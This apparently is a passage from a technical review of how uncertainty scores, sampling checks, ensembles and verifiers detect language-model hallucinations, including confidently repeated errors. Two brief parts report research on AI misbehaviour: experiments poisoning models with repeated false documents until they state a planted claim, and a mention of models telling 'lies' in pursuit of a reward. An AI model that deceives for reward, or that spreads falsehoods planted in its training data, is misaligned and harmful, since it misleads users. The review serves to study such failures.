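If the best score varies by dataset, it makes sense to combine several. Bouchard and Chauhan used a weighted average and tuned the weights on already graded answers. The weighted average ranked first or second by AUROC on four of the six datasets.

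Li and colleagues combine scores in a way that also limits false alarms. They collect about 1,000 questions that the model answers reliably. For a new question, they calculate each score and count how many of the reliable questions score at least as high on it. If 19 out of 1,000 do, the result is (19 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.02. A small value means the score would be unusual for a question the model answers reliably.

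The method flags the question if enough of these values are small. With seven scores, a 10% limit on false alarms and no extra safety margin, a single value would have to be about 0.006 or lower to trigger a warning alone. If all seven values are low, about 0.04 or lower is enough. The table gives the average AUROC over all the models and datasets tested.

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy from token probabilities | 0.689 |
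| Semantic entropy from counts | 0.809 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.820 |
| Lin, Trivedi and Sun's eigenvalue score | 0.875 |
| Simple average of the scores | 0.872 |
| Li and colleagues' combination | 0.894 |

These figures are probably too favourable to sampling checks. In most of the tests, Li and colleagues counted a question as correctly answered only if at least 18 of its 20 samples were right. A question that splits the samples counts as a hallucination even if the main answer is correct, so the labels partly depend on agreement between samples. When they relaxed the rule, the AUROC fell for every method, and for some by more than eight percentage points on one model. The labels may also explain why semantic entropy did much better with counts than with probabilities here, when Farquhar and colleagues had found little difference.

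Combining scores doesn't always help. On CoQA with Qwen3-4B, a newer model that writes longer answers, the scores based on counting groups became less reliable and made the combined score worse. Lexical similarity and the eigenvalue score each outperformed the combined score.

Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *BEACON*, report a larger gain from combining scores, but on weaker evidence. They pooled seven datasets and trained a classifier on 31 measurements of one 7-billion-parameter model's behaviour. It reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy alone. Within single datasets, it scored only 0.54 to 0.75. The share of wrong answers ranged from 27% to 85% across the datasets, so the classifier may have gained much of its advantage by recognising which dataset a question came from. It did worst on yes-or-no questions, where every wrong answer to a given question is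 the same.

None of these three comparisons included a leading commercial model from 2026, so they show more about how the scores compare with each other than about how many errors a sampling check would catch today.

### From ensembles to sampling checks

Both methods and researchers carried over to sampling checks from earlier work on ensembles and dropout. Mark Gales, who had developed ensemble measures for translation and speech with Andrey Malinin, co-wrote SelfCheckGPT. Yarin Gal co-wrote the 2015 paper on dropout as a measure of uncertainty and the study that used dropout to detect Dutch sentences. He also co-wrote both of the main papers on semantic entropy.

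The baselines in the 2023 paper on semantic entropy included single-model versions of Malinin and Gales's entropy and Fomicheva and colleagues' text comparison. With the largest model, semantic entropy did better than both.

Self-consistency came from research on decoding, and Manakul and colleagues mention it in their review of earlier work only as a way to improve reasoning. This voting method and the hallucination checks both sample repeatedly from one model, but they were developed for different reasons.

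The move to a single model kept only part of the ensemble mathematics. Aichberger and colleagues write the total uncertainty about an answer's meaning as a sum of two terms. The first, which they call aleatoric, is semantic entropy, the entropy of the model's own answers. The second, which they call epistemic, is the average distance between the model's answers and those of other models that would fit the training data. They estimate only the first.

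## What can one model's samples reveal about its own ignorance?

A model's samples show how widely it spreads probability over different answers, and a wide spread is often a sign that the model doesn't know the answer. The samples can't show whether another model trained on the same data would have answered differently, which is what disagreement within an ensemble measures.

### The formula with a single model

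With only one member, the disagreement term in the entropy formula is always zero, so the total entropy is just that member's own entropy:

H(p̄) = H(p₁)

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula attributes all of a deployed language model's uncertainty to noise, even when the real cause is missing knowledge.

Taking more samples does not recover the missing term. If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.6, the share of samples with that answer is typically off by about 15 percentage points with ten samples, 5 with 100 and 1.5 with 1,000. More samples therefore estimate the model's own probability more precisely, but they don't measure how likely the answer is to be correct.

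In the earlier three-model example, each model assigned a probability of 0.98 to a different answer. Total entropy was 1.10, with 0.99 coming from disagreement between the models. Ten samples from one of these models all agree about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), giving an estimated entropy of zero. With thousands of samples, the estimate settles at 0.11, the model's own entropy. If the ten samples instead come from all three models, four from one and three from each of the others, every sample is its model's preferred answer about 82% of the time, and the estimated entropy is then 1.09.

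A higher temperature doesn't solve the problem. At a temperature of 2, the probability of the model's preferred answer falls from 0.98 to 0.83, and the chance of ten matching answers falls to 16%. But this happens whether the preferred answer is right or wrong, so the extra variety doesn't help tell the two cases apart.

*Semantic Energy* (2025) makes a similar criticism of semantic entropy. Entropy depends on how probable an answer is compared with the model's other possible answers, and this relative probability can differ greatly from the chance that the answer is true.

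### Why a model's own entropy can reflect ignorance

The loss may matter less than the formula suggests, because pretraining pushes a language model to spread its probability when it lacks a fact. The penalty for each token in the training text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose the text gives the birthplaces of 100 obscure people whom the model can't tell apart, with 40 born in Paris, 30 in Lyon and 30 in Marseille. If the model gives Paris a probability of 0.98 and the other cities 0.01 each, its average penalty is 2.77. If it gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the penalty is 1.09, the lowest it can reach without telling the people apart.

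Samples from the better model would disagree about where any of these people was born. Each person has only one birthplace, so the disagreement would come entirely from missing knowledge, even though the single-model formula counts it as aleatoric.

If models are calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often they are right, the conflict in the three-model example should be rare. Suppose each model is right on 98% of the questions on which all three are this confident. Their error rates then add up to 6%. At least two models must be wrong in a complete conflict, so complete conflicts can occur on at most 3% of these questions. This fits what Abe and colleagues found with image classifiers, where disagreement rose largely because each network's own uncertainty rose.

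How far this argument applies to real models depends on their calibration, and Lin and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. They cite a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, which found that large enough models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions with suitable prompts. It also found that later training on human feedback can make models' reports of their own confidence less reliable.

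Rewarding correct answers can also remove the spread among samples. In the birthplace example, a model that always answers "Paris" is right 40% of the time, while one that names each city as often as it is the correct answer is right only 34% of the time. A reward for accuracy therefore favours repeating the best guess, which would make the samples agree even though the model had learned nothing new about these people.

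### Questions with many right answers

Even in a well-calibrated model, a wide spread of answers doesn't always mean ignorance. Asked to name a French city, a model might also answer Paris 40% of the time, Lyon 30% and Marseille 30%. The entropy is 1.09, the same as for the birthplace question, but here every answer is right. The samples alone don't distinguish the two cases.

Many ordinary questions are ambiguous to some degree. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) cites a finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google searches were ambiguous. For example, the answer to "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" depends on the country.

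*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example of asking how many levels Pac-Man has. Both 256 (the total) and 21 (the number before the difficulty stops rising) are valid answers. An error predictor based on semantic entropy gave the model's answer a 74% chance of being wrong. Adding an estimate of the question's ambiguity lowered this prediction to almost zero.

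They also measured how well semantic entropy identifies ambiguous questions. On AmbigQA, a set of searches labelled by people for ambiguity, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B, while a simple classifier using the model's internal state reached 0.73. Lin and colleagues describe a related 2024 result by Ahdritz and colleagues, who used small classifiers on a model's internal state to separate unanswerable questions from questions that a larger model could answer. So a model's internal state can contain information about the source of its uncertainty that its answers do not show.

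Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that disagree on how much ambiguity harms sampling checks. Tomov and colleagues proved that consistency among samples is guaranteed to track missing knowledge only if the question itself adds no uncertainty. The proof also covers ensembles, and in tests on ambiguous questions, both sampling and ensemble methods did little better than chance. Yang and colleagues, however, found that entropy and agreement among samples held up fairly well on questions with several answers.

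The problem is hard partly because nobody knows how a perfectly informed model should divide its probability among several right answers. According to *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026), Tomov and colleagues estimated this division by counting how often each valid answer appears near the question's keywords in three large text collections. The counts don't depend on any one model, but an answer that appears often in text may not be the one that best fits the question.

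The type of question also matters. *MAQA* (2024) found that having several answers reduced the AUROC of uncertainty scores much more on its own questions, many of which ask for several answers, than on AmbigQA. It attributes this difference to most ambiguous questions still being worded as if they had a single answer.

### Showing the model an earlier answer

In 2024, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed a way to separate ignorance from harmless variety with a single model, called iterative prompting. If a model has learned which answers are right, seeing one of them in the prompt should not change its next answer much. If it is guessing, it may copy what it sees. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), which adapts the method to computer code, follows these steps:

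1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Add one of the answers to the prompt and ask again. Repeat this with the others.
3. Group the answers by meaning.
4. Calculate the mutual information between the earlier answer and the next one.

For an earlier answer a and a next answer b, the mutual information is

I = Σ_a Σ_b P(a) P(b | a) ln[P(b | a) / P(b)]

where P(b | a) is the probability of b when a is in the prompt, and P(b) is its average probability over all the earlier answers. Suppose a model that is asked for a French city answers with the same 40–30–30 split whichever city it has just seen. The ratio inside the logarithm is always 1, so the score is zero. If a model that is asked for the birthplace repeats whatever city is in the prompt, the score is 1.09, the full entropy.

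The method did badly when Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested it. For each score, they trained a small network to predict errors, then measured how much accuracy improved as a system rejected the most doubtful answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, on a scale where 0 is a random order of rejection and 1 is a perfect one.

| Score | AmbigQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative prompting | 0.01 | 0.20 |
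| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Probability of the likeliest sampled answer | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy with true ambiguity labels | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy with predicted ambiguity | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Iterative prompting was nearly useless on AmbigQA, whose questions should suit it best, perhaps because models avoid repeating an answer already in the prompt. If a model never repeats the French city given in the prompt but keeps its other answers in the same proportions, the score is 0.41, even though the model lacks no knowledge. Models may also tend to copy from their prompts even when they could answer correctly without help.

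The mutual information score can't exceed the entropy of the earlier answers, so it is zero if they are all the same. Iterative prompting can remove false alarms on questions with many right answers, but it can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample.

The last two rows show that information about ambiguity helps, but the reason is less clear. Predicted ambiguity helped more than the true labels did, which shouldn't happen if the predictor had learned to recognise only ambiguity. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. The predictor may also have learned other signs that a question is hard. The researchers chose their settings using the same questions they report results on, so the figures may be somewhat too high.

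### Training on pairs of answers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, build a similar test into training. They compare it to letting a student look at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the subject. The method has three steps:

1. Collect two independent answers to every training question, for example from two experts.
2. Train the model to predict both answers, the second one with the first in view.
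3. To check a new answer, calculate its probability twice, once normally and once as if someone else had already given the same answer.

The confidence score for an answer y to a question x is the ratio of the two probabilities:

C(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | x, y already given)

Two experts asked to name a French city may give different answers, so the model learns that the first answer is little help in predicting the second. The probability of Lyon is 0.3 whether or not the model is given Lyon as the first answer, and its confidence score is 1. Two experts asked for someone's birthplace give the same city, so the model learns to copy the first answer. The probability of Lyon then rises from 0.3 to 1 when the model is given Lyon as the first answer, and its confidence score is 0.3, which is the chance that Lyon is right.

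During this method's training, copying the first answer lowers the penalty only when that answer provides information the model lacks. Iterative prompting instead relies on whatever copying habits a model already has.

Johnson and colleagues use coins to show why ordinary calibration isn't enough. A model can give heads a probability of 0.5 because the coin is fair, or because it can't tell apart two coins with opposite biases, and it is calibrated in both cases. Say the biased coins land heads 90% and 10% of the time. After one flip lands heads, the model's probability of heads on the next flip stays at 0.5 for the fair coin but rises to 0.82 for the coin with unknown bias. For that coin, the original probability times the increase is 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, the square of the 0.4 gap between the model's 0.5 and the true 0.9 or 0.1. Johnson and colleagues prove that this calculation gives the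 correct squared gap on average if the model is calibrated on pairs.

The test used small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict the share of people who chose each label. A harder version added extra categories and scrambled the middle of each picture. For each method, the table compares the estimated squared gap with the actual one.

| Method | Photographs: estimated | Photographs: actual | Harder version: estimated | Harder version: actual |
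|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| One network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version, but the disagreement among its members did not change. They apparently failed in similar ways, so comparing them revealed little. The network trained on pairs estimated its own error much more accurately in both versions. A single model can therefore estimate its own ignorance better than an ensemble does, provided its training data show how independent answers vary.

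Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model, with 19 million parameters, to make true statements about the digits of π. Early digits appeared more often in the training data, so the model learned them better. When asked about digit 2,506, which it had not learned, it produced "That's an even number" with a confidence of 0.53 and "That's the number six" with 0.29. The vaguer statement rightly scored higher, since about half of all digits are even. Filtering statements by this confidence score left a share of false ones similar to or lower than that left by filtering on probability or on the size of groups among the samples.

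The task was artificial and the model tiny, yet calibration was still imperfect. Confidence should never exceed 1, but it occasionally reached 10,000 or more, mostly when the model had produced a malformed statement. The method also needs access to token probabilities and two independent answers to each question, which ordinary training text rarely provides. Johnson and colleagues think developers could collect these pairs for a later stage of training. If the experts who write the answers share a misconception, though, the model will learn it with high confidence.

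### Do samples vary more on unfamiliar questions?

Ensembles of image classifiers disagreed more on unfamiliar pictures, and a useful sampling check should likewise find more varied answers to unfamiliar questions. Some examples suggest that it does. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when Kalai and colleagues asked it for an obscure birthday, and the π model's statements about digit 2,506 implied several different digits.

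Image classifiers also provide indirect evidence. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mucsányi and colleagues that compared many ways to estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The two kinds of scores ranked inputs very similarly, with correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, and aleatoric scores detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic scores did. If language models behave the same way, a single model's entropy would provide most of the warning that an ensemble could.

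Malinin and Gales's translation networks are a counterexample, since their total uncertainty usually fell when they copied French sentences instead of translating them. So samples probably vary more when an unfamiliar question leaves a model guessing among several answers, and less when the question triggers a strong habit. For instance, a model asked who wrote an invented book with a title much like a famous one might name the famous book's author in every sample.

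### Would disagreement among large models disappear anyway?

Kirsch (2024) argues in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that ensemble members may disagree less as they get larger, in which case an ensemble of very large models would add less than older results suggest.

The argument starts with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. For example, nine models could be split into three groups of three, each with one model confident of A, one of B and one of C. Each group's averaged prediction is one third for each answer, so the groups agree perfectly even though the models inside them disagree. With random groups, the averages converge as the groups get larger, and the disagreement between groups approaches zero.

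Kirsch confirmed this with groups of image classifiers, drawn from 24 trained on CIFAR-10. As the groups grew from one network to 12, they disagreed less with each other about photos of house numbers. Their disagreement also became a slightly worse way to tell those photos from familiar ones.

One hypothesis is that a single large network works like an ensemble because it averages the signals of many internal parts. Kirsch trained sets of ten networks on handwritten digits, with wider networks in each successive set. As width increased, the networks in a set disagreed less on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while accuracy stayed about the same. Even so, disagreement became slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images. Kirsch acknowledges that something other than internal averaging could explain the pattern.

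In the nine-model example, total entropy stays at 1.10 after grouping, but all of it now counts as the groups' own entropy. If large language models behave like such groups, sampling one of them would capture most of the spread that an ensemble would show. That would favor sampling checks, but Kirsch tested only image models and simple numerical tasks. The argument also concerns networks trained in the same way on the same data, so it doesn't predict that models from different developers will converge.

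### Do the two kinds of uncertainty suit language models?

Researchers disagree about whether "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are useful labels here. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the standard definitions contradict each other even in simple cases. Suppose only two models still fit the data, and one gives an event a probability of 0 while the other gives it 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models still possible.

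They also argue that the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty shifts during a conversation. When a user asks for the release date of the first Harry Potter film without naming a country, the uncertainty is irreducible if the chatbot must answer at once, but reducible if it can ask which country the user means.

The labels have even changed places in work on language models. Aichberger and colleagues call the entropy of a single model's answers aleatoric. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, adopt an approach from 2024 by Hou and colleagues that varies the question instead of the model. For "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", one version might ask about teams and another about players. The formula has the same form as before, with versions of the question in place of ensemble members:

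total entropy = average entropy for each version + disagreement between versions

Walha and colleagues call this disagreement aleatoric because it comes from the question's ambiguity. They classify the single model's entropy that remains once the question is clear as epistemic, and treat it as a sign of missing knowledge. Aichberger and colleagues call that same entropy aleatoric because of its place in the ensemble formula, whereas Walha and colleagues label it by its likely cause.

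Others would keep the distinction but broaden what counts as epistemic. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) includes uncertainty caused by a prompt's wording, since a better prompt can reduce it. Lin and colleagues argue that separating the causes of uncertainty has practical value because a system can then ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous and search when it lacks a fact. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms remain useful, especially for choosing training data, but ask researchers to state exactly what they mean by them.

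## How often is a model consistently wrong?

Larger language models make fewer errors than smaller ones, but the evidence so far suggests that both repeat the same wrong answer in every sample about equally often. The rate depends on the questions. Recent reasoning models repeated the same wrong answer on at most 1% to 2% of law school admission questions, but models are confidently wrong much more often on graduate-level science questions.

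### Counting self-consistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, gave self-consistent errors their name and counted them in four steps:

1. The model answers a question with greedy decoding.
2. A second language model compares this answer with the reference answer.
3. If the answer is wrong, the first model generates 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5.
4. An entailment classifier checks whether all 16 answers mean the same thing. If they do, the error is self-consistent. If even one differs, it is inconsistent.

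They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, using trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models got larger. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common, so they made up a growing share of all errors.

These totals don't show whether large and small models fail on the same questions. A larger model may correct some of a smaller model's self-consistent errors but repeatedly give the same wrong answer to other questions, where the smaller model's answers varied.

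A higher temperature would probably have lowered the count. For example, if a model chooses between two answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1, all 15 samples are wrong 3.5% of the time, compared with 40% at temperature 0.5.

### How detectors perform on them

Tan and colleagues then tested several error detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One set of questions mixed right answers with only self-consistent errors, and the other mixed right answers with the same number of inconsistent errors. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models and two datasets. The two classifiers predict errors from the model's internal state.

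| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Classifier trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Classifier trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy had the largest drop. Its AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors and from 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent ones.

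The low figures follow largely from the definition. A self-consistent error has zero entropy, so at best it ties with a right answer. If 90% of right answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is half of that, or 0.45. (The few results above 0.5 may come from differences between the ten samples used for the entropy and the 15 used to classify the errors.)

The other detectors, P(True) and the classifiers, are more informative because they don't compare samples in this test. They also did worse on self-consistent errors, so a model's internal state during these errors seems closer to its state for a right answer than it is during other errors.

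Together with the trend in model size, this could make semantic entropy less useful for larger models. Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors, and a large one makes 10 of each. With the average figures in the table, semantic entropy's AUROC would be 0.78 for the small model and 0.67 for the large one, even though the large model makes half as many errors.

### What semantic entropy claims to detect

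Farquhar and colleagues had already limited their claim to confabulations. They list three other causes of wrong answers: false training data such as common misconceptions, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. They consider it unhelpful to call all of these "hallucination". A near-chance result on self-consistent errors therefore does not contradict their claim.

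They also argue that confabulations are a major share of real errors. Their evidence is that semantic entropy did better than a trained classifier, even though the classifier could in principle detect other kinds of errors too. Tan and colleagues' later results weaken this argument. In their tests, a classifier trained on a different dataset matched semantic entropy on inconsistent errors and did much better on self-consistent ones, so semantic entropy's earlier advantage may have come partly from a weak classifier.

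### Checking the answer with a second model

Tan and colleagues' own remedy uses a second model, the verifier, to read the first model's answer. One classifier predicts an error from the first model's internal state, and another does so from the verifier's. The final score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's score + λ × verifier's score

They chose λ, a number between 0 and 1, by testing different values on separate questions. Adding a verifier raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 when the classifiers were trained on the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they were trained on the other one. The verifier reads the answer only once, so the method takes much less computation than sampling. However, it needs labelled training examples and access to both models' internal states.

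The idea came from comparing two models' errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This suggests that separately developed models often have different blind spots. But the Llama model was five times as large and may have known more of the answers. The strict definition of a consistent error also excludes questions on which Llama gave the same wrong answer in most but not all samples.

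A test with different verifiers helps separate the effects of model size and model family. Each verifier checked Qwen2.5-7B's answers on SciQ, and the only errors in the test set were self-consistent ones. Qwen2.5-7B's own classifier had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Verifier | Verifier alone | Both models combined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
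| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

The large Qwen model provided about four-fifths of the gain that the large Llama model did, despite coming from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B, the model it was checking. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using a more capable model rather than an independent one. But greater capability doesn't explain why adding the small Llama model helped, because it was a worse judge than Qwen2.5-7B. Its gain was about twice that of the small Qwen model. These differences are small and come from one model on one dataset.

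### Confident errors despite knowledge

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for these errors in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They kept only trivia and search questions that a model answered correctly with greedy decoding and in five samples. Then they changed the context. One version opened with a child asking for help with a school project, and another described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test.

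Some of the answers became wrong, and the researchers measured how certain the model was of each. They set the threshold for "certain" where it best separated right answers from wrong ones, but between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above it. This happened with semantic entropy and with two measures based on token probabilities.

The two contexts produced errors made with certainty on many of the same questions, far more than chance would predict. When the researchers used certainty to decide which answers to withhold, sampling let through more of the wrong answers than either of the other two methods.

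The percentages cover only errors on questions the model could otherwise answer. They don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers chose contexts that would cause errors. The Alice and Bob version, for example, contained deliberate spelling mistakes.

In a follow-up, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found that models were highly certain in 9% to 43% of the errors they made despite seeming to know the answer. To test whether the models really had the knowledge, the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to favour correct answers. This reduced errors where the model seemed to know the answer by up to 22%, compared with less than 8% for errors where it seemed not to. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "delusions" for a related group, high-confidence errors that persist when someone asks the model to reconsider.

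### The "confidently wrong" regime

Confident errors limit how much a system can improve its reliability by declining uncertain questions. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "confidently wrong" regime in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. If 25% of the answers with zero entropy are wrong, a system that answers only at zero entropy still has a 25% error rate, and its threshold cannot be made any stricter.

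They found such a floor when they tested Ministral 8B on biomedical questions. Entropy-based methods could not reduce the error rate to 15% while still letting the model answer a useful share of the questions. Adding a classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal state lowered the floor.

The size of the problem varied by model. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than the classifier for Llama 3.2 3B (0.88 against 0.81), but a lower one for Qwen3 4B (0.84 against 0.89). Many of the Qwen model's answers had zero entropy, including wrong ones, and the classifier could still separate some of these wrong answers from the right ones. All four models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Phillips and colleagues caution that frontier models may fail differently.

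### Recent reasoning models

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) provides some evidence on larger reasoning models. The LSAT is the main US law school admission test, with five options per question. Each model answered 1,037 questions from past tests five times. The table, calculated from Ku's figures, shows how many first-sample errors a majority vote corrected.

| Model | Errors in first sample | Corrected by the vote | Not corrected |
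|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30 | 13 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 14 | 11 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29 | 14 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30 | 9 | 21 |

At most about half of frontier models' first-sample errors on this test were self-consistent, since a vote can't correct an error that appears in all five samples. For GPT-5, the share was at most 10 in 28. Ku nevertheless concludes that the errors are deterministic, on the grounds that a model usually repeats the same wrong answer on the questions it misses.

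The results look much worse on GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions. Ding gave 48 of them to three newer Claude models, which reason internally, and took ten samples for each question. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the most common answer was wrong 43% of the time for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. Opus reached this level of agreement on 88% of the questions.

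These figures are rough. The sample is small, and 80% agreement is a looser standard than requiring every sampled answer to match. Some GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer marked as correct. A model's answers can also agree because it tends to choose options in certain positions. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content on only 56% of questions.

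None of these studies repeated Tan and colleagues' count on frontier reasoning models or tested the strongest models of late 2026. The rate of self-consistent errors in those models on open-ended factual questions is therefore unknown.

### False and misleading training data

Tan and colleagues did not determine the causes but suggested two possible ones, misconceptions in the training data and biases from later supervised training. False claims are common in training text. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) examined documents about disputed medical claims in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. An estimated 46,000 documents, about 31% of those on vaccines and autism, supported the false claim that the two are linked.

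Experiments show that such text can cause repeated errors. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on repeated false documents. In one condition, the models gave the false answer to a direct question 95.8% to 100% of the time. The effect was much weaker when the models had to use the claim in a game, where choices based on the false answer rose by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with training on true documents.

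Errors that follow a pattern seem to do more damage than random ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes small models trained on problems that each appeared once with a correct answer and once with a false one. A model that only copied these frequencies would give the correct answer half of the probability. With random false answers, the correct answer's share could rise to 59%. In a later test on larger models, its share fell from 55% to 43% when the false answers followed a rule the model could learn. Even then, the correct answer was more probable than the particular false answer in the training data, so this effect alone wouldn't make a model repeat that false answer in every sample.

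Removing false documents from the training text would not remove every self-consistent error, because accurate text can also mislead a model. If most people with a particular surname in the text come from one country, a model may confidently give that nationality to everyone with the name. In controlled experiments, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that stronger misleading correlations of this general kind caused more confident hallucinations, which detectors missed. Kalai and colleagues likewise show that pretraining on error-free text can still produce errors, although their birthday example involves varied guesses rather than one repeated answer.

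### Systematic reasoning faults

Other repeated errors come from the way a model reasons. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) asked models to predict the effects of real policies, some of which were counter-intuitive. A vote among ten runs raised accuracy from 79.6% to 80.5% overall, and from 69% to 71.9% on counter-intuitive cases with a clear effect in one direction. When the correct answer was an increase, 72% of the wrong answers predicted a decrease. The models seem to have applied the same mistaken intuition each time.

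Reasoning at length doesn't always correct a wrong first answer. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) asked Qwen3-8B for an immediate answer, then asked it to reason through the same question. It kept 26% of its initial errors on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and 62% on MuSR, which requires reasoning about stories. An 80-billion-parameter model kept 32% and 59%. These results don't show whether the first answer caused the later one, since a hard question could produce the same error both times.

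Recent reasoning models also make some errors when they know the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* checked what models knew about each of two answers, then asked them to choose between the two. When they knew both facts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were wrong 2.6% of the time, and GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 were wrong about 6% of the time. These error rates don't show how often a model would repeat the same mistake.

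### Training that narrows the range of answers

Post-training, the training a model receives after pretraining, can make its samples agree even when it has learned nothing new, as in the earlier birthplace example. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared models before and after this stage. Before post-training, nearly all the models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, so agreement among their samples closely matched their accuracy. After post-training, agreement often no longer matched accuracy.

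Simhi and colleagues found a similar difference in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. About 20% of errors despite knowledge had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the original Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. All nine models in Tan and colleagues' count were instruction-tuned, so the count can't show how many of the self-consistent errors existed before instruction tuning.

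Reasoning before answering can narrow the range further. Althoubi compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and found that wrong answers matched more often with it on. On benchmarks other than MATH-500, turning reasoning on also lowered the AUROC for detecting errors by agreement, from 0.87 to 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Because the parameters were identical, differences in training can't explain the drop. Althoubi cautions that the effect was not consistent across individual datasets.

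A model that answers more consistently is not necessarily safer. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied medical concepts across related prompts and how prone they were to known medical mistakes. Among models with similar medical knowledge, the more consistent ones were more prone to these mistakes. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict where the model would make them.

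## Can altering one model recreate an ensemble?

Altering one model recreates only part of what an ensemble provides. Small changes to the model's weights, its internal signals or the question can reveal uncertainty that ordinary sampling misses. But the altered copies all share the same pretraining, so they usually share any errors learned there.

### Small add-ons to shared weights

Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on a smaller dataset, usually for a particular task. An ensemble of fine-tuned copies needs only one pretraining run, but several complete copies of a large model take up a lot of memory. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, avoided this with low-rank adapters (LoRA). These are small sets of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. For ensemble member m, a weight matrix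 becomes

W_m = W* + α B_m A_m

where all members share the pretrained matrix W*, each member has its own thin matrices B_m and A_m, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Suppose W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million numbers. If B_m has eight columns and A_m has eight rows, together they contain only 80,000 numbers. An adapter for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model took 30 MB of storage, compared with 25 GB for the model itself.

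B_m starts at zero, so every member begins as an exact copy of the pretrained model. The members then diverge because A_m starts from different random values and each member is trained on the data in a different order. The order seemed to matter more than the starting values. Fort and colleagues had found the opposite for image classifiers trained from scratch, which start far apart.

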